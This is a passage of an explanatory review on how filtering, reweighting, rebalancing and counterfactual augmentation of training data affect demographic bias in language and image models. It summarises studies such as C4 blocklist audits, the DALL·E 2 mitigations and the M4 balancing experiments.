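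Preference training can itself disadvantage African American Language (AAL). *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research finding that reward models, which score answers during this training, often gave AAL texts lower scores, were about 4% less accurate on them on average, and steered conversations towards mainstream English. A developer who corrected the pretraining corpus could therefore reintroduce the prejudice during preference training.

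The design of the test also affects how much bias researchers find. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in the two dialects separately and then together, and reports more bias when the models compared them directly. A model that ranks job applicants also compares them directly, so a test that scores each application alone could underestimate its bias.

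## What happens to minority groups when training data are filtered?

Later training leaves many stereotypes in place, so developers also try to keep harmful text and images out of the corpus. Filtering removes items that a rule or classifier marks as toxic, sexual or low in quality. But filters rely on surface signs, such as particular words, that also occur in minority groups' own speech and in harmless writing about those groups.

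*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data. Some developers filtered with lists of banned words or websites, some with toxicity classifiers, and others with classifiers that compare each page with text the developers regard as good. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mentioned none of these methods. Most evidence about side effects therefore comes from filters that researchers can run.

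### Banned words

A blocklist is the simplest filter. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word on a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. One use of "sex" or "porn" was enough to get a page deleted, whatever its subject.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without its word blocklist. They sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others covered subjects such as medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they searched for, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on a deleted page. In a sample they read, most of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, the kind the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning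 "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not. Several of the deleted pages discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

The list of banned words used to filter C4 removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. One reason is that some words are slurs when outsiders use them but not when members of the group do, and filtering by word removes both uses. The labels are unreliable, since Deas and colleagues found features of AAL in fewer than half of the C4 texts that such a classifier picked out. The list explains only part of the shortage of AAL. By these figures, AAL makes up 0.07% of C4 and would have made up about 0.11% without the list.

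### Text that resembles Wikipedia

The developers of GPT-3 trained a quality classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then favoured web pages that resembled the first set. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools.

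A regression related each school's average score, from 0 to 100%, to the school's surroundings. The score rose by one percentage point for each doubling of local home values and by about 0.6 points for every ten-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. It fell by about 0.7 points for every ten-point increase in the rural share of the county's population. If homes near one school cost four times as much as those near another, 30 percentage points more of the adults had degrees, and the county was 50 points less rural, the first school's articles would score about seven points higher on average.

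These factors, together with school size and type, explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by five points, which could hurt groups whose members are already outnumbered by outsiders writing about them. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the score did not track accuracy.

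### Pages that are not English enough

Developers of English models also use language identification programs to estimate how likely a page is to be in English, and drop pages that score below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four such programs and six quality filters on 10.3 million websites. The team extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from each site's "about" page, but did not try to infer race or gender.

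A filter that removed the pages scored lowest by CLD2, a language-identification program, was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages were in English but full of names that CLD2 did not recognise as English, and others gave the same content in two languages. Many Eastern Asian sites also sold equipment, a subject that scored low in every region, but all four programs tested still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after topic was controlled for.

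Different filters can also have opposite effects on similar groups. When Lucy and colleagues removed the 10% of pages that least resembled Wikipedia, about 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" disappeared, but pages by people who called themselves "mummy" were among the most likely to survive a strict language filter. Nearly all the filters removed writing by organisations more often than writing by individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour organisations' more polished writing. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

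### Matching pictures to captions

Developers of image datasets often use CLIP to discard pictures whose captions do not seem to describe them. CLIP converts the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, u and v, and the filter calculates their similarity:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The filter keeps a pair if s is above a cutoff. LAION-400M used a cutoff of 0.3, so the images in which Girrbach and colleagues counted people had already passed such a filter.

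Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the filtering method to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for dataset design, and kept the top 30%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, a far higher rate than captions in any other language.

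To examine gender, the team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a subsample and used about 11,000 pictures in which it found a single face. By the software's labels, pictures of men outnumbered those of women by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so the share showing women fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter discards a larger share of a group that is already scarce. The pattern did not hold for race. White people were the largest group, but pictures that the team's method labelled as Black or Latino passed the filter more often than those it labelled as White. Pictures labelled as Asian passed least often.

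The filter also changed associations. Captions that mentioned "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also contained a word for men than a word for women. Hong and colleagues caution that CLIP may not cause every gap, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions.

### How OpenAI offset a filter's effect

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post, gives a rare account of a developer finding and treating such a problem. OpenAI wanted to keep violent and sexual images out of its image generator's training data, so it trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each category and had people label the difficult cases. It set the cutoffs to catch nearly all such images, even though this produced many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's rules.

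OpenAI then trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the unfiltered images and one on the filtered ones. When prompted with "a ceo", the first produced more images of men than women, and the second produced images of men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected this happened because its training images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers might be biased as well.

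Word counts in the captions supported this explanation. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Those losses would turn an even split into about 48% women and 52% men, which seems too small a change to explain the CEO pictures by itself. The filters may have removed some kinds of pictures of women more than others, or the model may have exaggerated the change.

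To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets to estimate which dataset an image came from. Each image x that survived filtering then received a weight:

w(x) = P(unfiltered given x) / P(filtered given x)

An image that the classifier gives a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts four times in training. The ratio estimates how much more common such images were before filtering, so the weights restore roughly the original mix. OpenAI chose a weak classifier so that it would recognise broad types of image without learning the filters' exact rules. With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

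This method restores the original proportions, including the shortage of women among the CEOs. It also cannot recover the variety in the deleted pictures, because it only gives more weight to those that remain.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company loosened the broad filters used for earlier versions and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, partly to reduce bias against generating women. The people in images from early tests were mostly white, young and female, but the testers chose what to ask for, so this does not show how much the filter changes contributed.

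### Harm filters tested in 2026

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified named people, looked up their gender and origin in a dataset built from Wikidata, and counted the mentions that each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

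| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
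| Quality classifier (popular web pages) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the five harm filters, listed first, removed the largest proportion of mentions from one of the two groups of women. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from sexual content that developers may have good reason to remove. The harm filters also had little effect on women's overall share of mentions, which was 21.5% before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five. The second quality classifier had a much larger effect, raising women's share to 24.7%. These results cover people with Wikidata entries, who tend to be well known, and may not hold for everyone else.

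The quality classifiers were also poor at removing harmful text. The second one kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the work to words for gender identities and nationalities. In philosophy, epistemic injustice means wronging people as sources of knowledge. The team tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers. If filters and guardrails both remove mentions of a group, the chatbot learns less about the group and cannot pass on some of what it did learn.

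| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American | Western European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% | 46.4% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 29.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% | 6.5% |
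| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% | 37.9% |

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how often the filters remove text overall. The 76.8% figure means that the Shutterstock list flagged about three-quarters of the sentences in this set that mention transgender people. The filters could still seldom flag writing about transgender people in general. The very high rates for Central Americans may come from a batch of similar sexual pages. Still, all three guardrails flagged sentences in this set more often when they mentioned women or transgender people, although the guardrails' developers define harm differently.

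Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate how often such systems are wrong, because the team chose many of the sentences for being ones on which the systems disagreed. Some flags were clearly mistakes, such as the Dolma classifier's flagging of a description of how to examine warts. Other cases had no obvious answer. The students marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible.

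### The case for filtering

Despite these side effects, developers have good reasons to filter. OpenAI's filtered copy of GLIDE generally produced less graphic material than the unfiltered one, even when asked for it. Hostile text can also teach a model prejudice. Dodge and colleagues took a model pretrained on C4 and asked it questions that the accompanying stories did not answer, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to choose Jewish people for favourable descriptions and Arab people for unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that models learn stereotypes from their data.

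Udagawa and colleagues tried a more targeted filter on their sample of web sentences. They deleted sentences that showed negative regard for a group until such sentences made up at most 1% of those about the group. In sentences about Arab people, the frequency of "terrorist" fell to 46% of its earlier level and that of "assaults" to 26%, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common. The team did not train a language model on the filtered sentences, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. The method can also delete accurate reporting, such as a sentence describing three white men who made racist comments as they attacked someone. A model trained on few such reports might learn less about racism.

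### Can toxic text make a model easier to correct?

A model that has seen little toxic text may be worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at most kinds of question answering. They then tested whether some exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct later.

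Researchers trained versions of OLMo 1B, a small language model, on the same amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice. The uncorrected models became more toxic as the share rose, which directly supports the usual argument for filtering.

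The team then used a correction called inference-time intervention. It finds a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the signals away from it as the model writes. The shift does less damage if that direction has little overlap with those for other concepts. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length one), Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

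Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

An entanglement value of zero means a concept doesn't overlap with any other, and one means it overlaps completely with at least one other. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. Simple classifiers that read OLMo's internal signals detected toxic text slightly better when OLMo was trained with 25% 4chan data than with none.

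With strong correction, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the corrected model trained on C4 alone, but toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan text became too high. Li and colleagues do not recommend a 25% share. Without the correction, a model trained on 4chan text would produce more toxic output than one trained on clean data. The experiment measured toxicity in general, so it does not show whether stereotypes about particular groups become easier to remove.

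### What to measure before and after filtering

A developer can start with each group's pass rate, the fraction of its items that survive a filter. The effect on its share of the corpus is

new share = old share × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)

Small differences in pass rates add up over several filters. If 90% of a group's pages and 95% of all pages pass each of five filters, the group's share of the corpus falls by about 24%. Each filter could look acceptable when tested separately, so the developer should also compare the group's share before the first filter with its share after the last.

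To check whether a filter removed the right items, people have to read random samples of the deleted and surviving items for each group and record how many deleted items were harmless and how many harmful ones got through. Pass rates do not show this. Some of the readers should be members of the group, since outsiders may mistake the group's ordinary speech for abuse. The review requires keeping the deleted items, at least temporarily. Dodge and colleagues could examine what the blocklist had removed from C4 only because a version made without it was available.

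The developer can also check which words appear with each group before and after filtering, since a group can keep its share of the corpus while losing most mentions of its members as engineers. The developer can then train small models on both versions, as OpenAI did, to see whether the differences affect the output. Each version needs several training runs because the random seed alone can change a model's bias scores, as Yahia and colleagues found.

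## Does balancing real data reduce bias?

Balancing real data usually reduces a model's bias, but by less than it reduces the bias in the data. The best evidence concerns gender in image models, and there is little comparable research on language models. When OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's training data, it only restored the mix of images that existed before filtering. Rebalancing goes further by moving the data towards a target the developer chooses.

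### Dropping, repeating and reweighting

A developer can drop items about an overrepresented group, repeat items about an underrepresented one, or give each item a weight that sets how much the model learns from it. In the made-up corpus of 1,000 captions, repeating the women's captions makes the groups equal in size but leaves association bias at 0.08. Dropping 400 of the 700 men's captions at random has the same result, because about 30 of the remaining 300 mention an engineer, compared with six of the women's 300.

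To remove that gap as well, the developer has to keep only six of the men's engineer captions and fill the other 294 places with captions about men that don't mention an engineer. The corpus still has 600 captions, but only 12 of them mention an engineer, down from 36. Weighting the captions avoids this loss. If each of the 70 engineer captions about men counts 0.54 times and each of the six about women counts 6.33 times, the total stays at 76 and is split evenly, but half of what the model learns about engineers then comes from six captions.

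Associations are also harder to fix because there are so many of them. With five groups, there are five shares to correct, but pairing each group with 50 occupations gives 250 associations. A picture of an older woman working as a doctor counts towards several of these, so removing it to correct one can unbalance another.

### How M4 works

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote the Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) algorithm for this problem. The "moments" are statistics of the data. First-order statistics describe how common each group is, and second-order statistics describe how often a group and an occupation appear together.

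M4 gives every image-caption pair a weight q between zero and one, which is the chance of keeping it. Let sₖ be 1 if the pair shows group k and 0 if not, and let yᵣ do the same for occupation r. With πₖ as the group's target share, M4 looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

| average of q × (sₖ − πₖ) | ≤ ε_R

| average of q × (sₖ − πₖ) × yᵣ | ≤ ε_D

Both ε values are small tolerances. The condition on the first line gives each group its target share of the pairs that M4 keeps. Multiplying by yᵣ excludes pairs without occupation r, so the condition on the second line gives each group the same share of the pairs that show the occupation. For example, if women are half of the people and half of the engineers, men are no more likely than women to be engineers.

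Many sets of weights might do this, so M4 chooses the set that minimises

½ × average of u × (q − η)² + V × (total breach of the conditions)

Here η is the fraction of the data to keep, u is the usefulness of an item, and V is the penalty for breaching a condition. The formula keeps the weights as even as possible and allows small breaches when the conditions conflict. M4 updates its solution one item at a time, so it can handle billions of items.

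The labels come from an image classifier and a keyword search of the captions. M4 balances the image and caption labels separately because merging them can hide a bias. In an eight-item example, half the pictures of one group show the occupation and none of the other group's do. If an item counts whenever its picture shows the occupation or its caption mentions it, the occupation appears equally common in both groups, but the pictures a model learns from would still differ between them.

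Imperfect labels can still be useful for balancing. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) used a face classifier to guess the gender of people in unlabelled photographs, then trained it on equal numbers of people it had guessed to be men and women. This cut the difference in its accuracy between men and women by 44%. However, the classifier only had to recognise gender, which is much simpler than portraying people.

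### What happened in 150 models

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on one billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, Google's private collection of web images. They trained some models on the original data and others on data that M4 had balanced for perceived gender and occupation. Balancing removed only about 10% of the pairs, probably because most web images don't show anyone whose gender a program could label.

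A third version of the data was also balanced for 42 proxies, which are objects such as briefcases, helmets and computers that might indirectly link a gender to an occupation. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, a model may still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which appears mostly with men elsewhere. Girrbach and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why data on welders alone may not predict how a model draws them.

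To measure representation bias in the models, the team tested whether they matched each of 8,000 varied images more closely to "man" or "woman". Balancing reduced the models' overall preference for "man", and adding proxies often reduced it further. When the team switched datasets for the last 10% of training, the model's preference moved strongly in the direction of the new data. A developer can therefore correct this bias with a short final round on balanced data, but can also bring it back by using unbalanced data in that round.

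Balancing also reduced association bias, which the team measured by comparing how strongly each model matched photographs of men and women with occupations. Here, though, the improvement depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and it made little difference whether that data came first or last. Fine-tuning an existing model on a small balanced set is therefore a weak remedy for associations such as the one between women and nursing. The team recommends using balanced data from the start.

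Adding proxies made association bias worse, probably because M4 could not satisfy all the extra conditions at once and so balanced the occupations less well. Using an incomplete list of proxies is also risky in theory, because removing some indirect links can strengthen the effect of those that remain.

Balancing the data made no significant difference to how accurately the models labelled people as men or women, so the reduction in bias did not come from losing the ability to recognise gender.

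### Effects on quality

Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. This happened because M4 had removed images of people. An object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. Few images in ImageNet, a standard classification test, have labels related to people, but about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard matching test, have captions that mention people. When the researchers removed images of people at random, they saw the same pattern.

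They then kept the pictures and replaced words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with "the person" and "people". This largely avoided the change in quality, but it also removes information that a model needs to draw a woman when a user asks for one, so it doesn't suit every use equally well.

Better data and a newer design also offset the loss. The team trained SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on ten billion examples after removing poorly matched image-caption pairs. With balancing, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and its score for finding the right COCO caption rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

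To measure association bias in SigLIP, the researchers repeatedly gave it images of one man and one woman and recorded which it matched to an occupation such as nurse. The table gives the percentage-point gap between how often it picked the man and how often it picked the woman for the most biased occupation.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
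| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 means about 65%. Balancing therefore left most of the bias in place, although this version of the data included proxies, which had made association bias worse in the CLIP models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is worthwhile but not enough, and that developers should combine it with changes to training or the finished model.

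The experiments cover two perceived genders and models that match text with images. Image generators often use such a model to interpret prompts, so the results are relevant to image generators but don't show how the generated pictures would change.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Google has since used M4's filters for models it released. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that representation bias in one large model fell from 35.5% in the previous version to 7.3%. This means the old model chose "man" for about 85% of random images and the new one for about 57%. In a smaller model, the bias fell only from 35.6% to 19.4%.

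The new models also differed in their training methods and used captions in more languages, so M4 may not explain the whole fall in bias. More languages alone probably don't explain it either, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP had a bias of 37.3%. Tschannen and colleagues give no figure for association bias, which had been the harder problem. The models also remained much worse at recognising household objects from poorer homes. The gap in accuracy between income groups fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 percentage points.

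Collecting more web data instead of balancing it may not reduce gender bias. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared datasets of one, ten and 100 billion image-text pairs, giving each model the same amount of training. Trained on these datasets, the largest model preferred "male" for 86.8%, 85.0% and 86.6% of random images respectively. Going from ten to 100 billion pairs did not reduce its association bias between gender and occupation either.

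The extra data did help with rare subjects. One model's accuracy at identifying where household photographs came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs. A bigger crawl contains more examples of uncommon things, but also the same stereotypes in much the same proportions.

The team also rebalanced languages. Seven of them, including Māori, Swahili and Telugu, together made up only 0.8% of the data, and the team raised each to 1%. The model became much better at matching captions in these languages and slightly worse in the others, and its average across all languages improved. For Māori, which had started at 0.001%, this meant training on each pair about a thousand times as often. Repetition worked well here because the aim was to teach the model languages it had barely been trained on. It would not change how the captions in those languages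 portray women or older people.

### Choosing data for language models

Developers of language models already reweight their data, but seldom by demographic group. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when people define the categories to be weighted, they most often use a text's source or topic. These weights can still change who is represented. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American Language's share of RedPajama-v2 is about 200 times its share of FineWeb-Edu, so a developer who takes more text from one and less from the other also changes the mix of dialects.

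*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reports that reweighting training data sources improved a language model's results on various tasks, but states that this is not evidence of improved fairness.

Nothing on the scale of the M4 experiments seems to exist for language models. *The Role of Data Selection on the Fairness of Large Language Models*, a project at Purdue University's CERIAS, is designed to vary the demographic make-up of the pretraining corpus while keeping the same type of model, similar to BERT. Its researchers plan to measure bias after pretraining and again after fine-tuning, which could show whether any benefit lasts through fine-tuning. The project has not announced any results.

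Related work examines what happens when developers select a small part of a dataset to save computing. Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, prove that a subset chosen only to represent the whole dataset well can serve small groups badly. For group j, the extra error is at least proportional to

σⱼ² × ρⱼ / m

where m is the size of the subset, σⱼ² is a variance term for the group, and ρⱼ is the size of the full dataset divided by the size of the group. For a group that makes up half the data, ρⱼ is 2, and for one that makes up 2%, it is 50. If their variances are equal, the minimum extra error is 25 times as high for the smaller group.

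The effect of data selection on bias is hard to predict. *The Effect of Coresets on Demographic Bias in Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Barham, 2026) tested several selection methods on text classifiers. The methods changed the gaps between demographic groups, but whether a gap grew or shrank depended on the dataset and the group. A developer therefore has to test each method on the data they plan to use.

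### Collecting images with consent

New data can add people whom rebalancing cannot, such as many different women engineers instead of the same six. It can also come from people who have agreed to take part and described themselves. Sony AI's FHIBE dataset, published in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants were paid, reported details such as their ancestry and pronouns, and can withdraw their images.

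Sony built FHIBE to test models, and it is far too small for pretraining. Each of the CLIP models above was trained on about 100,000 times as many images. Cost is the main obstacle to building a larger dataset of this kind. If a photograph with consent and self-reported labels cost $10 (an invented figure), a million of them would cost $10 million and make up only 0.1% of a billion-image corpus. A small dataset can still improve a large one indirectly if it is used to measure how often the classifiers that label web images are wrong about each group.

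### Language data from communities

Communities can also collect data on their own terms. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 300 hours of speech in ten days by asking Māori speakers to read sentences aloud. It kept control of the recordings and uses a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from them. In the Aya project, about 3,000 volunteers helped produce roughly 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, which the organisers released in 2024.

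These collections come from the language's own speakers, which addresses the problem of learning about a group mainly from outsiders. But volunteers may be younger, better educated or more often online than other speakers. The amount of data also suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, and if language models behave like CLIP, brief training on better data will do little to change associations learned earlier.

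### Corpora from selected sources

Some developers have instead built large text corpora from sources they are allowed to use. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled *Common Corpus*, about two trillion tokens of text and code that are out of copyright or openly licensed. It is about a third of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. It includes government documents, scientific papers, books and newspapers, with at least ten billion tokens in each of nine languages. It overlaps little with web corpora, containing less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Two small models trained on Common Corpus performed about as well as others of their size.

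*GPT-NL Public Corpus* adds 36 billion tokens of Dutch, much of it gathered in cooperation with Dutch organisations. Its developers excluded sources whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. Copyright holders grant these licences, and they are often not the people described in the text, so a person named in an official report may not have agreed to this use.

Privacy rules can narrow the range of people who appear in training data. The GPT-NL team turned facts from Wikidata, an open database, into Dutch sentences, but left out anyone without a Wikipedia page to protect privacy. This part of the corpus therefore describes only people who were already prominent. The team also translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch, which adds Dutch text but does not represent more Dutch speakers.

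The most serious problem for representation is that books and newspapers in the public domain tend to be old, because copyright usually lasts for decades after an author's death. Many of those in Common Corpus date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and its Dutch text is mostly about 140 years old. The archive works in GPT-NL's corpus are all at least 100 years old. Much of this writing comes from societies in which women could not vote and European states ruled colonies, and it presents those arrangements as normal.

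Langlais and colleagues filtered their public-domain text for toxicity, but a novel with no toxic language in which every doctor is a man would pass such a filter. Their corpus also records when each document was created, so a developer can give recent text more weight. Doing so would leave much less Dutch text to train on.

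## How are synthetic counterfactual examples made, and where do they go wrong?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) makes new examples from those already in a corpus, whereas rebalancing reuses the existing ones. A program copies a real example, changes the person's gender, race, age or religion, and leaves everything else the same. This works well for changing gender in many sentences, but much less well for changing age or religion, or for editing pictures.

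### Swapping words and names

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method and defined it. Let D be a dataset of texts x with correct answers y, and let c be an operation that swaps the gendered words in a text. The augmented dataset is

D ∪ {(c(x), y)}

Each text in a labeled dataset gets a copy with the demographic terms swapped and the label unchanged, because an unbiased model should treat the two alike. Text for training a language model has no labels, so the copy is just added as more text.

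A program that swaps words using a list of pairs, and always turns "her" into "his", would change "Laura is a skilled engineer who taught herself to code, and her boss praised her" to "Laura is a skilled engineer who taught himself to code, and his boss praised his." Lu and colleagues checked each word's part of speech, so that "praised her" becomes "praised him", but the engineer is still called Laura. To avoid calling Queen Elizabeth "he", they also left gendered words unchanged when those words referred to someone with a name, so their improved version would not change the sentence about Laura at all.

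Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen a bias. If a text about Tom calls him a powerful executive, its copy still says "he", and the corpus now links men with executives twice. They therefore swapped names too, pairing the 2,500 most common names of each gender in US birth records by both frequency and how strongly they indicate gender. Pairing by frequency alone could match John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have. Pairing by gender alone could match James with the much rarer Sybil, which would then appear mostly in sentences originally written about men.

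Adding names to the word list lets Laura become Anthony, but any gap in the list still causes errors. Tokpo and Calders (2024) tried the method on real biographies in *FairFlow* and got an Anthony who learned programming by "teaching herself", because the list did not include "herself". Another biography ended up with a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because "bachelor" and "master" have more than one meaning. Even a complete list can produce nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a sentence about a woman's hot flashes during menopause being changed to describe a man's.

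### Which captions to swap

Adding a gender-swapped copy of every text doubles the corpus and gives it unnatural statistics. For example, almost every word then occurs an even number of times. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore suggested tossing a coin for each document to decide whether to swap all its gendered words or leave it unchanged.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) calls CDA two-sided when a model trains on both the originals and the copies, and one-sided when it trains only on the copies. Görge and colleagues' one-sided method also swaps in only one direction, from the larger group to the smaller, and replaces each original with its copy.

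To see why the direction matters, suppose that in the made-up corpus of 1,000 captions, 21 of the women's captions and seven of the men's mention a nurse.

| | Original | Copy of every caption added | Coin toss (on average) | 200 men's captions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of men / women | 700 / 300 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Engineers, men / women | 70 / 6 | 76 / 76 | 38 / 38 | 50 / 26 |
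| Nurses, men / women | 7 / 21 | 28 / 28 | 14 / 14 | 5 / 23 |
| Representation bias | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Association bias, engineers | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Association bias, nurses | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |

Adding a gender-swapped copy of every caption removes both biases, and would do so for any other occupation. Replacing 200 randomly chosen captions of men with captions of women makes the groups equal in size but leaves 60% of each association bias. It also reduces the number of male nurses from seven to five. To get more male nurses, a developer has to swap women's captions too.

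### Grammatical gender

In many languages, changing one noun means changing the words around it. In Spanish, "Laura es una ingeniera experta" (Laura is a skilled engineer) becomes "Anthony es un ingeniero experto", with a new article, noun and adjective.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, make counterfactual sentences in four steps. A program first works out the sentence's grammar, including which words depend on which, and then changes the gender of one noun. Next, a statistical model scores how well each linked pair of words agrees and chooses the best combination of genders for the other words, with a preference for leaving them unchanged. Finally, another model writes out the new word forms.

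The method produced the right form for about 90% of the other words in 136 Spanish sentences and 87% in 111 Hebrew ones. Most of these words did not need to change, which inflates the scores. The method found only about 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It struggled, for instance, with "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) when the phrase describes one man. Because two nouns joined by "and" can refer to different people, the method may make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine.

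### Models that rewrite text

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a model on examples instead of writing more rules. Over five months, 524 crowd workers helped produce 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, and the rest were split almost evenly between race and age. The model receives a passage, a word in it that refers to someone, and the group that person should now belong to. Given a passage about Laura, the word "Laura" and the group "man", it should change the name and every pronoun that refers to her, including "herself".

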